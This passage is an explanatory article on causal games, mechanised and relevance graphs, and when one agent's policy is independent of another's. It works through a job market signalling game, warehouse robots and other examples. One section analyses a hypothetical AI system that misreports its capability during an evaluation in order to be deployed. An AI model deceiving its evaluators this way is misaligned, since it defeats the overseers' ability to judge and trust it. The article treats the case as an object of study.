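# Designing incentives for interacting AI agents with causal models, and making one agent's policy independent of another's

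## Agents, policies and causal graphs: the background

Incentive design means choosing rules, payments and information so that agents pursuing their own aims bring about a result the designer wants. The agents may be people, firms or AI systems. A designer dealing with a single agent has only one response to predict, but when there are several, the best choice for each usually depends on what the others do, so a change aimed at one agent can alter the behaviour of the rest. A causal game represents such a situation with a diagram, whose arrows show cause and effect and what each agent can see, together with the probabilities and payoffs that determine what the agents will do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games for questions in which causes and strategies both matter.

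Suppose that firms read a university degree as a sign of hard work, and that a government starts allocating university places by lottery. A forecaster who treats hiring practice as fixed will assume that firms keep favouring graduates. But a place won in a lottery is no evidence of hard work, so a firm that knows about the lottery has no reason to keep its old practice. Hiring changes even though nobody changed the rules on hiring, and the forecast is wrong. In the worked example below, it sometimes even has the wrong sign. Supply chains are similar. Fox (2024) notes in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that the effect of a disruption at one producer depends on how the other agents in the chain adapt and on whether they know about it.

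Economists study the general problem as mechanism design. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, describe its aim as modifying a game to obtain a desired social outcome or a desired behaviour from the agents. Much of the difficulty is that agents have private information and will not reveal it against their own interest. For the sale of a single item, the textbook solution is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Whatever the others bid, no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them, so the seller gets honest bids and each bidder can ignore the others' bids. The committee for the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics credited Leonid Hurwicz with starting the field and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson with developing it. It listed trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and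 voting procedures among the field's uses.

### Decision rules, best responses and equilibrium

An action is what an agent does at one decision, such as hiring a particular applicant. A decision rule gives the probability of each available action at that decision, for each thing the agent might observe. For example, a firm that sees only an applicant's education might hire every graduate and hire each non-graduate with probability one half. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules, one for each decision it makes.

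A decision rule includes responses to observations that never occur. For example, a firm may intend to reject applicants without a degree but never meet one, because every worker goes to university to avoid being rejected. The firm's hiring records then don't show this intention, but the firm would act on it if something kept an applicant from going to university.

Each agent has a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent, and expected utility is its average over everything that chance and the agents' policies may produce. Write πᵢ for the policy of agent i, π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others, and EUᵢ for agent i's expected utility. Then πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ if

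EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every alternative policy π′ᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium every agent's policy is a best response to the policies of the others, so nobody gains by changing policy alone.

A game may have many equilibria, and the definition does not select one. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, or ask whether a statement holds in every equilibrium. The definition also requires agents to find their best responses exactly. A policy learned through training, such as reinforcement learning, may be only approximately a best response, or not one at all.

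### The job market game

The running example is a version of Michael Spence's 1973 signalling game, with numbers from Hammond and colleagues. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer a job, using an automated hiring system that has access to the worker's education but not temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. University lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and adds nothing to the worker's value to the firm. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 1 by rejecting one, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's.

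| Worker | University | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | No | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | No | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

To find the equilibria, let *a* be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and *b* the probability that it hires a non-graduate. A hard-working person expects 5*a* − 1 from going to university and 5*b* from not going, so they prefer to go when *a* − *b* is more than 1/5. For a lazy person the threshold is 2/5. So if graduates' advantage in hiring is large enough to draw any lazy people to university, it draws all the hard-working ones too.

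The firm cares about education only as evidence of whether an applicant is hard-working. If an applicant with a given education is hard-working with probability *m*, hiring yields 3*m* − 2(1 − *m*) = 5*m* − 2 on average, and rejecting yields −*m*. Hiring is better when *m* exceeds 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 the firm is indifferent. An applicant the firm knows nothing about is hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm hires them.

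In one kind of equilibrium, nobody goes to university. Non-graduates are then a representative sample of all workers, and the firm hires all of them, so a degree can't improve a worker's chance of being hired. The equilibrium holds for any probability, from 0 to 1, that the firm would hire a graduate. The worker's payoff is 5.

In another equilibrium, every worker goes to university. Graduates then have the same mix of hard-working and lazy people as the population, and the firm hires them all. Lazy workers will go only if the firm's chance of hiring a non-graduate is at most 3/5. This limit doesn't lower the firm's payoff, because no non-graduate ever applies. The worker gets 4 if hard-working and 3 if lazy, for an average of 3.5.

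Perfect sorting, with hard-working people at university and lazy people outside it, is not an equilibrium. The firm would hire all graduates and nobody else, so lazy people would give up 2 to gain 5. There is an equilibrium with partial sorting, in which lazy people stay away from university and hard-working people are indifferent about going. Every graduate is then hard-working, so *a* = 1, and indifference requires *b* = 4/5. The firm will randomise over non-graduates only if exactly a third of them are hard-working. If hard-working people go to university with probability *x*, their share among non-graduates is (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*), which equals 1/3 when *x* = 1/2. The worker gets 4 whatever their temperament, because a hard-working graduate gets 5 − 1 and a non-graduate gets 4/5 of 5.

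No other equilibrium exists. In the only remaining candidate, all hard-working people go to university and lazy people randomise over whether to go. All non-graduates would then be lazy, so the firm would hire none of them. At least half of the graduates would be hard-working, so the firm would hire all of them. Lazy people would therefore strictly prefer going to university and would not randomise.

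The firm gets 0.5 in each of the three. By hiring everyone it would make 3/2 − 2/2 = 0.5, and in every equilibrium hiring everyone is among its best responses. In the first two it does in fact hire everyone who applies. In the third it is indifferent about non-graduates, and direct calculation agrees: graduates contribute 1/4 × 3, hard-working non-graduates 1/4 × 11/5 and lazy ones 1/2 × (−8/5), which sums to 0.5. So the firm never profits from the information in a degree, and the worker bears the whole cost of it. In the partly sorted equilibrium that cost is 1, of which 0.25 is the expected burden of study and 0.75 comes from lost job offers, since the worker finds a job with probability 17/20. (Mishra and colleagues print 9/10 for this probability, which does not follow from the equilibrium.)

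### Observing and intervening

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. With the graph goes a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proposed such diagrams as a mathematical language for combining statistical information with knowledge of the subject. Fox explains them with an example of Pearl's. The season affects whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains, the sprinkler and the rain affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement tends to be slippery. The probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable:

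Pr(season) × Pr(sprinkler | season) × Pr(rain | season) × Pr(wet | sprinkler, rain) × Pr(slippery | wet).

Seeing the sprinkler running tells someone about the season, and therefore about the chance of rain, but turning it on tells them nothing about either. The do-operation represents turning it on. To calculate the effect of do(sprinkler = on), we delete the arrow from season to sprinkler, remove the factor Pr(sprinkler | season), and set the sprinkler to "on" in the other factors, leaving them otherwise unchanged. Only variables downstream of the sprinkler can change. A softer intervention replaces the sprinkler's factor with a new one instead of fixing a value, as when a timer runs the sprinkler on random days.

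Leaving the other factors as they were is a substantial assumption, and statistics from the undisturbed system cannot establish it. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, notes that the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all express the same statistical fact, that A and C are independent given B. The direction of an arrow therefore has no causal meaning until someone supplies it. Dawid does so by adding a node for each possible intervention. The node for A records how A got its value: somebody set it, or the node is "idle" and A developed naturally. Observing A = *a* and imposing A = *a* give the same answer about B only if

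p(B | A = *a*, idle) = p(B | A = *a*, somebody set A to *a*),

and Dawid thinks that one can very rarely justify this for a bare pair of variables.

In the job market, observing a worker at university and sending one there give different expected payoffs. In the partly sorted equilibrium, only hard-working people choose university, so an observer who sees a worker there can infer that the worker is hard-working and that the expected payoff is 4. If someone instead sends a worker to university regardless of temperament and without the firm's knowledge, that worker is lazy with probability 1/2. The firm still makes an offer, as it does to every graduate, so the expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The payoffs differ because temperament affects both education and payoff, and the do-operation cuts its link to education.

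The causal game for the job market has five variables: temperament (a chance variable), the university decision, the hiring decision, and a utility for each party. Arrows run from temperament to the university decision and from the university decision to the hiring decision. The worker's utility has arrows from temperament and both decisions, while the firm's has arrows only from temperament and the hiring decision. An arrow into a decision represents information available to the agent making it. There is no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision because the firm cannot see temperament, and none from the university decision to the firm's utility because education has no direct value to the firm. The two decisions have no probability distributions until the agents choose their decision rules. The game then becomes an ordinary causal graph with probabilities, and the do-operation applies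 as usual.

### When the firm knows about the change

In Hammond and colleagues' version of the lottery from the opening, each worker goes to university with probability 1/2, whatever their temperament. If the firm keeps its old decision rule, the worker's expected payoff is ½(5*a* − 1.5) + ½(5*b*), with *a* and *b* taken from the earlier equilibrium. If the firm knows about the lottery, it can infer that graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be hard-working, and its best response is to hire everyone. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

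| Equilibrium before the lottery | Worker's payoff before | Forecast with the firm's rule fixed | Payoff once the firm adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | 5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Half of the hard-working go | 4 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everybody goes | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

If some or all workers went to university before the lottery, the fixed-behaviour forecast is that the lottery harms the worker, but the worker actually gains. The forecast's arithmetic and causal arrows are correct. The error comes from treating the firm's decision rule as a process like the wetting of a pavement, which works the same way whatever changes elsewhere.

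That treatment is right if someone sends the worker to university in secret, because the firm then has no reason to change its decision rule. The worker's payoff is 3.5 in the two equilibria where the firm hires all graduates. In the equilibrium where no worker went to university, the payoff can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, because that equilibrium doesn't determine how the firm treats a graduate. Hammond and colleagues list only the two end values. They call the secret change a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and the announced lottery a pre-policy intervention. To represent both in one diagram, they add the decision rules as variables, with arrows showing what each rule responds to. They call the result a mechanised graph.

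### Where causal games come from

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to draw a single decision maker's problem, with chance events, decisions and utilities as nodes. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* later related these diagrams to Pearl's account of cause and effect, but did not add strategic interaction.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to several agents. Later work usually cites the journal article of the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). Their main concern was computation. In one of their examples, a road is built from north to south, and each landowner along it decides what to build after seeing only the plots immediately to the north. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while a game tree grows exponentially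 because it needs a branch for every sequence of events. To take advantage of this more compact form, Koller and Milch worked out when an agent needs to know one decision rule in order to optimise another, a question that incentive designers have since adopted for their own purposes. The arrows between chance variables in these diagrams need not represent causes, so the diagrams do not in general support the do-operation.

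In 2002, Dawid published an article on influence diagrams for causal modelling, with extra nodes for the mechanisms that generate each variable. According to Hammond and colleagues, that work did not investigate how the mechanisms depend on one another. In a game, the mechanisms are interdependent because agents choose their decision rules in response to each other and to the payoffs. The causal games of 2023 combine the multi-agent diagrams with mechanism nodes and require the arrows to be causal whatever policies the agents adopt. They also cover counterfactual questions, such as what a worker who skipped university would have earned if they had gone.

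In the 2023 framework, each intervention is visible either to all the agents or to none. A year later, Mishra and colleagues allowed each agent to know about any subset of the interventions. In their job-market example, the worker has another offer that the firm does not know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that it has not disclosed to the worker.

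## Drawing the model and finding which decision rules depend on which

The lottery forecast was wrong because the firm chooses its hiring rule based on how workers behave, and the causal game for the job market has no arrow for this dependence. A mechanised graph adds such arrows. To draw one, a designer has to work out which decision rules respond to which, and most of this can be done without numbers.

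### From a description to a mechanised graph

Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots that is simple enough to draw from scratch. Robot one fulfils orders and moves either quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it may break something. Robot two keeps the warehouse in order. It decides whether to patrol after seeing how fast robot one moves, but without seeing whether anything is broken. A patrol repairs breakages but may obstruct robot one. Robot one gains by completing orders, especially quickly, and loses by breaking things. Robot two gains if everything ends up in good repair, but loses a little by patrolling because it uses energy.

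The designer first lists the agents, their decisions, what each agent observes before deciding, their payoffs and the chance events. Here the agents are two robots, each with its own payoff, and the chance event is a breakage. Robot one chooses the speed without observing anything, and robot two observes the speed before making its patrol decision. The designer then draws the arrows. Speed has an arrow to breakage, which it affects, and one to the patrol decision, because robot two observes it. Robot one's payoff has arrows from speed, breakage and patrol, and robot two's has arrows from breakage and patrol. Each missing arrow is also an assumption. By leaving out an arrow from breakage to the patrol decision, for instance, the designer assumes that robot two cannot inspect the shelves before it sets off.

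These five variables take their values when the robots play the game. Hammond and colleagues call them object-level variables. The designer now gives each one a mechanism variable, which determines how it gets its value. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule. For a chance event or a payoff, it is a set of parameters, such as the probability that moving quickly breaks something. The designer then draws an arrow from each mechanism variable to the variable it governs.

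The last arrows to add are those between mechanisms. They can end only at decision rules, because only agents choose how to behave in light of everything else. At first, any decision rule might respond to any other mechanism, so with five mechanisms there are four arrows into each robot's rule and eight in all. The whole diagram is a mechanised graph. We then delete the arrows between mechanisms that make no difference. The mechanisms and the remaining arrows between them form the relevance graph.

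### How the agents choose

Whether a mechanism affects an agent's decision rule depends on how the agent picks that rule. If a firm hires at random, nothing workers do affects its rule. So for each decision, the designer must state which rules the agent might pick given all the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues call this mapping a rationality relation. Several rules may be equally good, so the relation can allow more than one, but it must always allow at least one.

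Best response is the usual choice. An agent that settles for "good enough" might instead pick any decision rule whose expected utility is within ε of the best. Relations can also describe agents that randomise every action or minimise their own payoff. An outcome of the game is rational if every decision rule satisfies its relation given the others. In the job market, when both sides use best responses, the rational outcomes are exactly the three kinds of equilibrium found earlier.

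That match with Nash equilibrium holds because each party there makes a single decision. If an agent makes several, requiring each rule separately to be a best response is weaker than requiring a Nash equilibrium. Suppose an agent can stay out of a room and get 0, or enter and then either take a prize worth 1 or pay a fine of 1. Its policy is to stay out, and to pay the fine if inside. Changing only the rule for entering would lower its payoff to −1, and changing only the rule for the room would leave it at 0. Each rule is therefore a best response, yet changing both would yield 1. Subgame perfection, a stricter relation, excludes this policy because it also requires good choices in situations the policy never reaches.

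### Reading independence from a graph

The tests for deleting arrows rely on d-separation, a way to tell from a graph whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another to an observer who already knows certain other variables. It involves checking every path between the two, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. Pearl's sprinkler example contains each relevant pattern.

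The season affects the sprinkler, which affects whether the pavement is wet. Once we know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the season gives no more information about the pavement along this path, so knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path. The same is true of a fork, such as the season affecting both the sprinkler and the rain, where knowing the season blocks the path between them.

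A collider, where two arrows meet, does the opposite. A sprinkler and rain both wet the pavement. The path between them is blocked for someone who knows nothing about the pavement, but seeing that it is wet opens the path. If the sprinkler then turns out to be off, rain becomes more likely. Seeing that the pavement is slippery has the same effect, because wetness makes it slippery.

A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The two are then independent, given the known variables, in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If a path stays open, they are dependent in at least one such distribution.

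### Two tests for whether a mechanism matters

Consider agent i choosing a rule π for a decision D. Its expected utility is

EUᵢ = Σₒ Pr(o) Σ_d π(d | o) E[uᵢ | d, o],

where o ranges over what the agent may observe at D and d over its actions. Only utilities downstream of D count, because the decision cannot affect the others. Apart from the agent's own rule, the sum contains two quantities: how likely each observation is, and what payoff to expect after making that observation and taking a given action. Fox uses a version of this sum to prove the best-response test below. A mechanism that changes neither quantity cannot change which rules are best.

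Koller and Milch test whether the rule at another decision D′ matters to the rule at D by looking for an effect on the expected payoff. They attach a new parent to D′ that represents its rule, then check whether D and its parents d-separate this new node from the agent's utilities downstream of D. If not, the rule at D′ is strategically reachable and the arrow stays. Hammond and colleagues apply the same check to the parameters of chance events and payoffs.

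Their Proposition 3 gives the corresponding test for best responses. Write M for the mechanism in question, Pa_D for the parents of D, and U_D for the agent's utilities downstream of D. Provided there are any such utilities, M matters to the rule at D if and only if

¬(M ⊥ U_D | D, Pa_D)  or  ¬(M ⊥ Pa_D),

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", ¬ means "not", and the graph used for the check has no arrows between mechanisms. The part before "or" is strategic reachability. The part after it detects any effect on how likely the agent's observations are.

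This extra condition matters only when an observation has probability zero. Otherwise, an agent that knows the best action for each observation doesn't need to know how often each one occurs. When an observation has probability zero, every action is equally good, because the agent never has to take it. If some other mechanism changes so that the observation becomes possible, rules that prescribe a bad action there stop being best responses. Strategic reachability does not account for this effect. It suits agents that choose well even in situations that never arise, and Hammond and colleagues show that it corresponds to subgame perfection.

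### The tests on the job market

The job market also has five mechanisms: the share of hard workers, the two sets of payoff parameters and the two decision rules. The tests give these results:

| Mechanism | Matters to the worker's rule: strategic reachability | Matters to the worker's rule: best-response test | Matters to the firm's rule: both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard workers | No | Yes | Yes |
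| Worker's payoffs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoffs | No | No | Yes |
| Worker's decision rule | – | – | Yes |
| Firm's decision rule | Yes | Yes | – |

The firm's rule matters to the worker's rule because a path runs from the firm's rule to the hiring decision and on to the worker's utility. The worker knows their own temperament and whether they went to university, but neither variable is on this path, so the path stays open. In the earlier calculation, a hard-working person compares 5*a* − 1 with 5*b*, where *a* and *b* are the firm's rule.

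In the other direction, the firm's rule depends on the worker's rule, even though the firm sees whether each applicant has a degree. A path runs from the worker's rule to the university decision, back up to temperament and down to the firm's utility. The university decision is a collider on this path, and the firm observes it, so the path is open. The firm needs to know which workers go to university to infer temperament from a degree. If everyone goes, half of graduates are hard-working and the firm should hire graduates. If only lazy people go, it should reject every graduate. Koller and Milch point out the same pattern in a card game, where one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet.

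The worker's payoffs don't matter directly to the firm. The only arrow out of these parameters goes to the worker's utility, and every path that continues from there is blocked because the worker's utility is an unobserved collider on it. The arithmetic gives the same result. The firm compares 5*m* − 2 with −*m*, where *m* is the proportion of hard workers among applicants with a given education. The overall share of hard workers and the worker's rule determine *m*, so once these are known, the worker's payoffs don't affect the comparison.

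The worker's payoffs can still affect the firm's rule indirectly, because they matter to the worker's rule, which matters to the firm's. Suppose university became so unpleasant for lazy people that going lowered their payoff by 6 instead of 2. Perfect sorting would then be an equilibrium. Hard workers would go and get 4 instead of 0, while lazy people would stay away, since going would get them −1. The firm would hire every graduate and reject everyone else, although its own payoffs had not changed. A designer therefore has to follow the arrows of the relevance graph from one mechanism to the next to find everything a change might affect.

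The tests give different results on whether the worker's decision rule depends on the share of hard workers. Under strategic reachability it does not, because the worker knows their own temperament, and this knowledge blocks every path from the share to the worker's utility. For example, suppose the firm hires all graduates and nobody else. A hard-working person then gets 4 by going to university and 0 by not going, and a lazy person gets 3 by going and 0 by not going, so going is better for both whatever the share of hard workers.

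Under the best-response test, the worker's decision rule depends on the share of hard-working workers, because the share affects how likely each temperament is, and the worker observes temperament. The effect appears only at the extremes. If every worker is hard-working, any rule that sends hard workers to university is a best response, whatever it prescribes for lazy ones, because there are none. Once there are a few lazy workers, a rule must send them to university too to be a best response. Moving the share from 1/2 to 2/3 does not change which rules are best responses, as long as the firm's rule stays the same.

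In equilibrium the firm's rule may change. If the share fell to 1/4, the firm would reject graduates if everyone had a degree, so the equilibrium in which everyone goes to university would disappear. This effect occurs through the firm's rule, so both tests allow for it.

### Solving order and cycles

When the relevance graph has no cycles among the decision rules, the designer can solve the game one rule at a time, starting with a rule that depends on no other. The warehouse is a case of this under strategic reachability. Robot two sees how fast robot one moves, and knowing robot one's rule would tell it nothing more about breakages. Robot one does need to know robot two's rule. Fox gives these expected payoffs, with robot one's first:

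| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Robot two's best rule is to patrol if robot one moves quickly and to save its energy otherwise. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so both speeds are rational.

The best-response test adds an arrow from robot one's rule to robot two's, which creates a cycle. It does so because there is an equilibrium in which robot two patrols whether robot one moves quickly or slowly. Robot one then prefers to move quickly, which gets it 2 instead of 1. Robot two's rule would be wasteful if robot one moved slowly, but that never happens in this equilibrium, so the rule still counts as a best response. A designer who believes that robot two would behave sensibly whichever speed robot one chose should use subgame perfection and drop the arrow.

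In the job market, each rule depends on the other under both tests, so neither can be worked out first. The designer has to find pairs of rules that are best responses to each other, as in the earlier search for equilibria, and more than one pair may qualify. Such cycles can also make learning unstable when agents keep adjusting to one another. Fox describes a variant in which the firm cares whether an applicant has a degree but not whether they are hard-working. The cycle then disappears under strategic reachability, and the designer can work out the firm's rule before the worker's.

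Larger games often mix the two cases. The designer puts two rules in the same group if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other rules. The designer then solves each group jointly, after any groups it depends on. In the road example, where landowners build in turn from north to south, each landowner's rule depends on the rules of the neighbours across the road and directly to the south. It doesn't depend on the rule of the neighbour to the north, because the landowner can see what that neighbour has already built. The groups are therefore pairs of owners on opposite sides of the road.

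Koller and Milch tested this method with three types of building and three possible values for each owner's private information. With four landowners, the standard table of all combinations of deterministic policies would have 3⁶⁰ entries. Their method solved the game for a road with 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes, and the running time grew polynomially with the number of plots. The method saves little computation when most of the decision rules belong to one large cycle, because those rules still have to be solved together as a single game.

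Finding the relevance graph takes little time by comparison. Koller and Milch show that the time needed to check every pair of decisions grows only with the square of the number of variables. In their 2001 diagrams, the arrows point the other way, from a dependent rule to the rule it depends on, so a reader comparing publications needs to check which convention each one uses.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software for analysing these diagrams and computing their equilibria. The Python library PyCID, which Fox documents, lets a designer build the diagrams in code and solve them. Fox reports that, in the best case, splitting a game into parts makes finding an equilibrium exponentially faster than working from the game tree.

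### Missing arrows and present arrows

If the relevance graph has no arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule, the mechanism makes no direct difference to that rule under any payoffs and probabilities that fit the causal graph, so the designer doesn't need to know their actual values. Koller and Milch also prove that if several decision rules are each strategically irrelevant to a given rule, changing all of them at once doesn't affect which choices are best at the decision that rule governs.

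A present arrow is much weaker evidence. It means only that some choice of payoffs and probabilities creates a dependence, and the actual game may have different ones. Suppose the firm gained 1 by hiring a lazy worker instead of losing 2. Hiring an applicant would then yield 1 + 2*m* on average and rejecting one would yield −*m*, so hiring would be better whatever a degree revealed. The causal graph would not change, so it would still give an arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's. But a firm that chose well for every kind of applicant would hire everybody, whatever workers did.

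Even when one decision rule depends on another, a particular change in the second may be too small to alter the first. With the original payoffs, the firm's best action for a group of applicants changes only when the proportion of hard workers in the group crosses 1/3. If the proportion among graduates rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the firm still hires them all. A designer who finds an unwanted arrow should therefore calculate whether the changes they expect would alter the decision before redesigning anything.

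### Mechanisms that respond to each other

Causal models normally assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one does not change the others, and learning about one reveals nothing about the others. This assumption is why we could delete one factor in the sprinkler calculation and keep the rest.

This assumption fails in games, as Hammond and colleagues note. The announced lottery changed the worker's rule and, through it, the firm's. Knowing one rule can also reveal the other. An observer who learns that the firm would hire at most 3/5 of non-graduates can conclude that every worker goes to university, because the firm hires a larger share of non-graduates in both other equilibria.

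The failure affects only the decision rules. No arrows lead into the parameters of chance events and payoffs, so a designer can treat these in the usual way. If agents know about a change to any mechanism, its effects spread along the arrows of the relevance graph. In a model with one agent, replacing a variable's probability distribution directly has essentially the same effect as intervening on its mechanism, provided the agent has sufficient recall (discussed in the next part). With several agents, the results can differ greatly because the others may respond to a change in the mechanism.

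### What the model assumes

The tests are reliable only if the graph omits no arrows that should be there, so that variables it shows as independent really are. Suppose the firm's hiring system also reads an essay, and hard-working people write better ones. A designer who leaves the essay out of the graph will misjudge what the firm can infer from a degree, and may also get wrong which decision rules depend on which. If the agent is a trained system and nobody is sure what it responds to, experiments may help to recover the graph.

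A model can predict the effects of interventions only if its arrows represent causal relationships as well as the correct independences. Counterfactual questions require a structural causal game, in which separate variables with no parents hold all the randomness, including the randomness in the agents' choices. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on structural causal games.

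Another assumption is that every agent has sufficient recall, meaning that there are no cycles among its own decision rules under strategic reachability. Under this assumption, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision. An agent that remembers all its past actions and observations always has sufficient recall, and so does one that forgets only things that don't matter.

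A small game shows what can go wrong without it. An agent chooses heads or tails twice, and cannot remember its first choice when making the second. An opponent, who sees neither choice, also picks heads or tails. The agent wins if its two choices match each other and differ from the opponent's, and otherwise the opponent wins. Because the agent cannot coordinate two separate coin tosses, it does best by always choosing the same side. But the opponent's best response is to pick that side too, which gives the agent a reason to switch and the opponent a reason to follow, so no equilibrium exists. If the agent could toss one coin before the game and use the result for both choices, it would win half the time and there would be an equilibrium. The problem cannot arise in the job market, since each party makes only one decision.

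### When agents disagree about the game

The mechanised graph also assumes that all the agents know the true parameters and know that the others know them. Hammond and colleagues call this a common prior assumption and leave relaxing it to others. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption and lets agents hold different beliefs about which game they are playing and about what the others believe.

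In one example, an AI system is being evaluated. Its capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system reports a level, truthfully or not, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human is testing for honesty and can see the true capability. They get 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. But the system believes this is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only the report and gets 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability.

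In the game the system believes it is playing, its best plan is to report low capability every time. It expects the human to deploy it, since deployment would gain the human 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. In reality, the human deploys only honest systems. A system with high capability is caught lying and stays undeployed, so the expected payoff is 0.8 for the system and 0.9 for the human, whereas honesty would have given each of them 1. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game.

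The relevance graphs also differ. In the true game, the human sees both the capability and the report, which together show whether the system is honest, so, by strategic reachability, the human's rule doesn't depend on the system's reporting rule. In the game the system believes it is playing, the human has to infer capability from the report, so each rule depends on the other, as in the job market. A designer who analysed only the true game would miss what drives the system's behaviour. The tests apply to each believed game separately, but Foxabbott and colleagues don't define a single graph for the whole situation.

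Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many possible games and values and no agent forgets anything. But such equilibria can be hard to justify. The human is certain that the system's version of the game is false, so any behaviour the human's policy specifies for that version counts as a best response, even acting at random. The system believes that both sides accept its version, so it has no reason to expect a rational human to act at random in it. They therefore propose another solution for agents whose beliefs about each other's beliefs go only finitely deep. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and finds its best response. Each higher level then responds to the one below.

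### Other ways to combine games and causes

*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) models systems such as markets and power grids that settle into an equilibrium through feedback. It puts the agents' actions into a causal model that may contain cycles, whereas causal games put the cycles among the decision rules. Suppose each of two sellers raises its price by half of any increase in the other's. If an outside cost initially raises the first seller's price by 1, feedback brings that seller's total increase to 4/3 and the other's to 2/3.

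An intervention in this framework can fix a variable, alter a payoff, change who is playing, or change the rule that selects among equilibria. The model then computes the new equilibrium. All four assume that the system adjusts, so none directly represents a secret change made after agents have settled on their policies. The framework also has a graphical test for independence. The test is reliable if each set of feedback equations has a unique solution, but it can miss some independences. The job market has several equilibria, so a designer would have to supply a rule for selecting one, whereas Hammond and colleagues report a set of answers. The approach fits best when the designer has data from a system with continuous quantities and a stable equilibrium.

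*Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) addresses a different gap in standard game theory. People often have an instinctive choice, which may reflect circumstances they can't consciously observe. In the paper's model, an agent can follow its instinct, ignore it, or use it as information, for example by doing the opposite.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each stay silent or betray the other. Hidden circumstances, such as the competence of their lawyers, affect both their instincts and their payoffs. If they ignore their instincts, the usual reasoning leads both to betray, and each gets −1.9. If their instincts track the circumstances well, following those instincts would give each prisoner 0. If their instincts are systematically wrong, following them gives each about −2.4, but doing the opposite gives each 0, and neither can gain by changing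 alone. The ordinary payoff table is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it which approach is better.

Maiti and colleagues build an instinct into the definition of an action, though a causal game could instead represent it as a chance variable that the agent observes before deciding. Their approach is useful when a designer works with agents that have habits and may or may not learn to override them.

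## Stating what policy independence requires

Suppose a designer wants the firm's hiring rule not to depend on how workers decide whether to go to university. This requirement can mean several things, and a game may meet it in one sense but not another.

In every version, we change one agent's policy, keep everything else the same, and ask whether another agent's rational choices change. R(ρ, θ) is the set of rules that are rational for an agent when the other agent's policy is ρ and the payoffs and probabilities are θ. There is policy dependence if this set changes with ρ, and policy independence otherwise. This definition follows Hammond and colleagues, who compare whole sets of rules.

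### Independence for every payoff and probability

The strictest version requires R(ρ, θ) = R(ρ′, θ) for all policies ρ and ρ′ and every θ that fits the causal graph. The designer checks this by applying the reachability tests and confirming that no arrow runs from the other agent's rule to this agent's rule. Mishra and colleagues use this version when they require the firm's rule to be independent of the worker's.

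Koller and Milch give an example in which Alice wants a sea view from her patio, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks it. She may poison the tree. Bob can't see whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Once he knows the tree's condition, its chance of surviving doesn't depend on what made it sick. So he can choose his rule without knowing Alice's, whatever the doctor costs and however strong the poison is. The independence is one-way, because Alice needs to know Bob's rule to work out whether poisoning the tree would get her the view.

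This result assumes that Bob would choose sensibly even in situations that never arise. Under the best-response test, Bob's rule would depend on Alice's, just as robot two's rule depended on robot one's in the warehouse, so the requirement must specify how the agents choose.

A missing arrow excludes only direct dependence. To exclude indirect dependence too, the designer has to check that no chain of arrows leads from one rule to the other.

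### Independence for the actual payoffs

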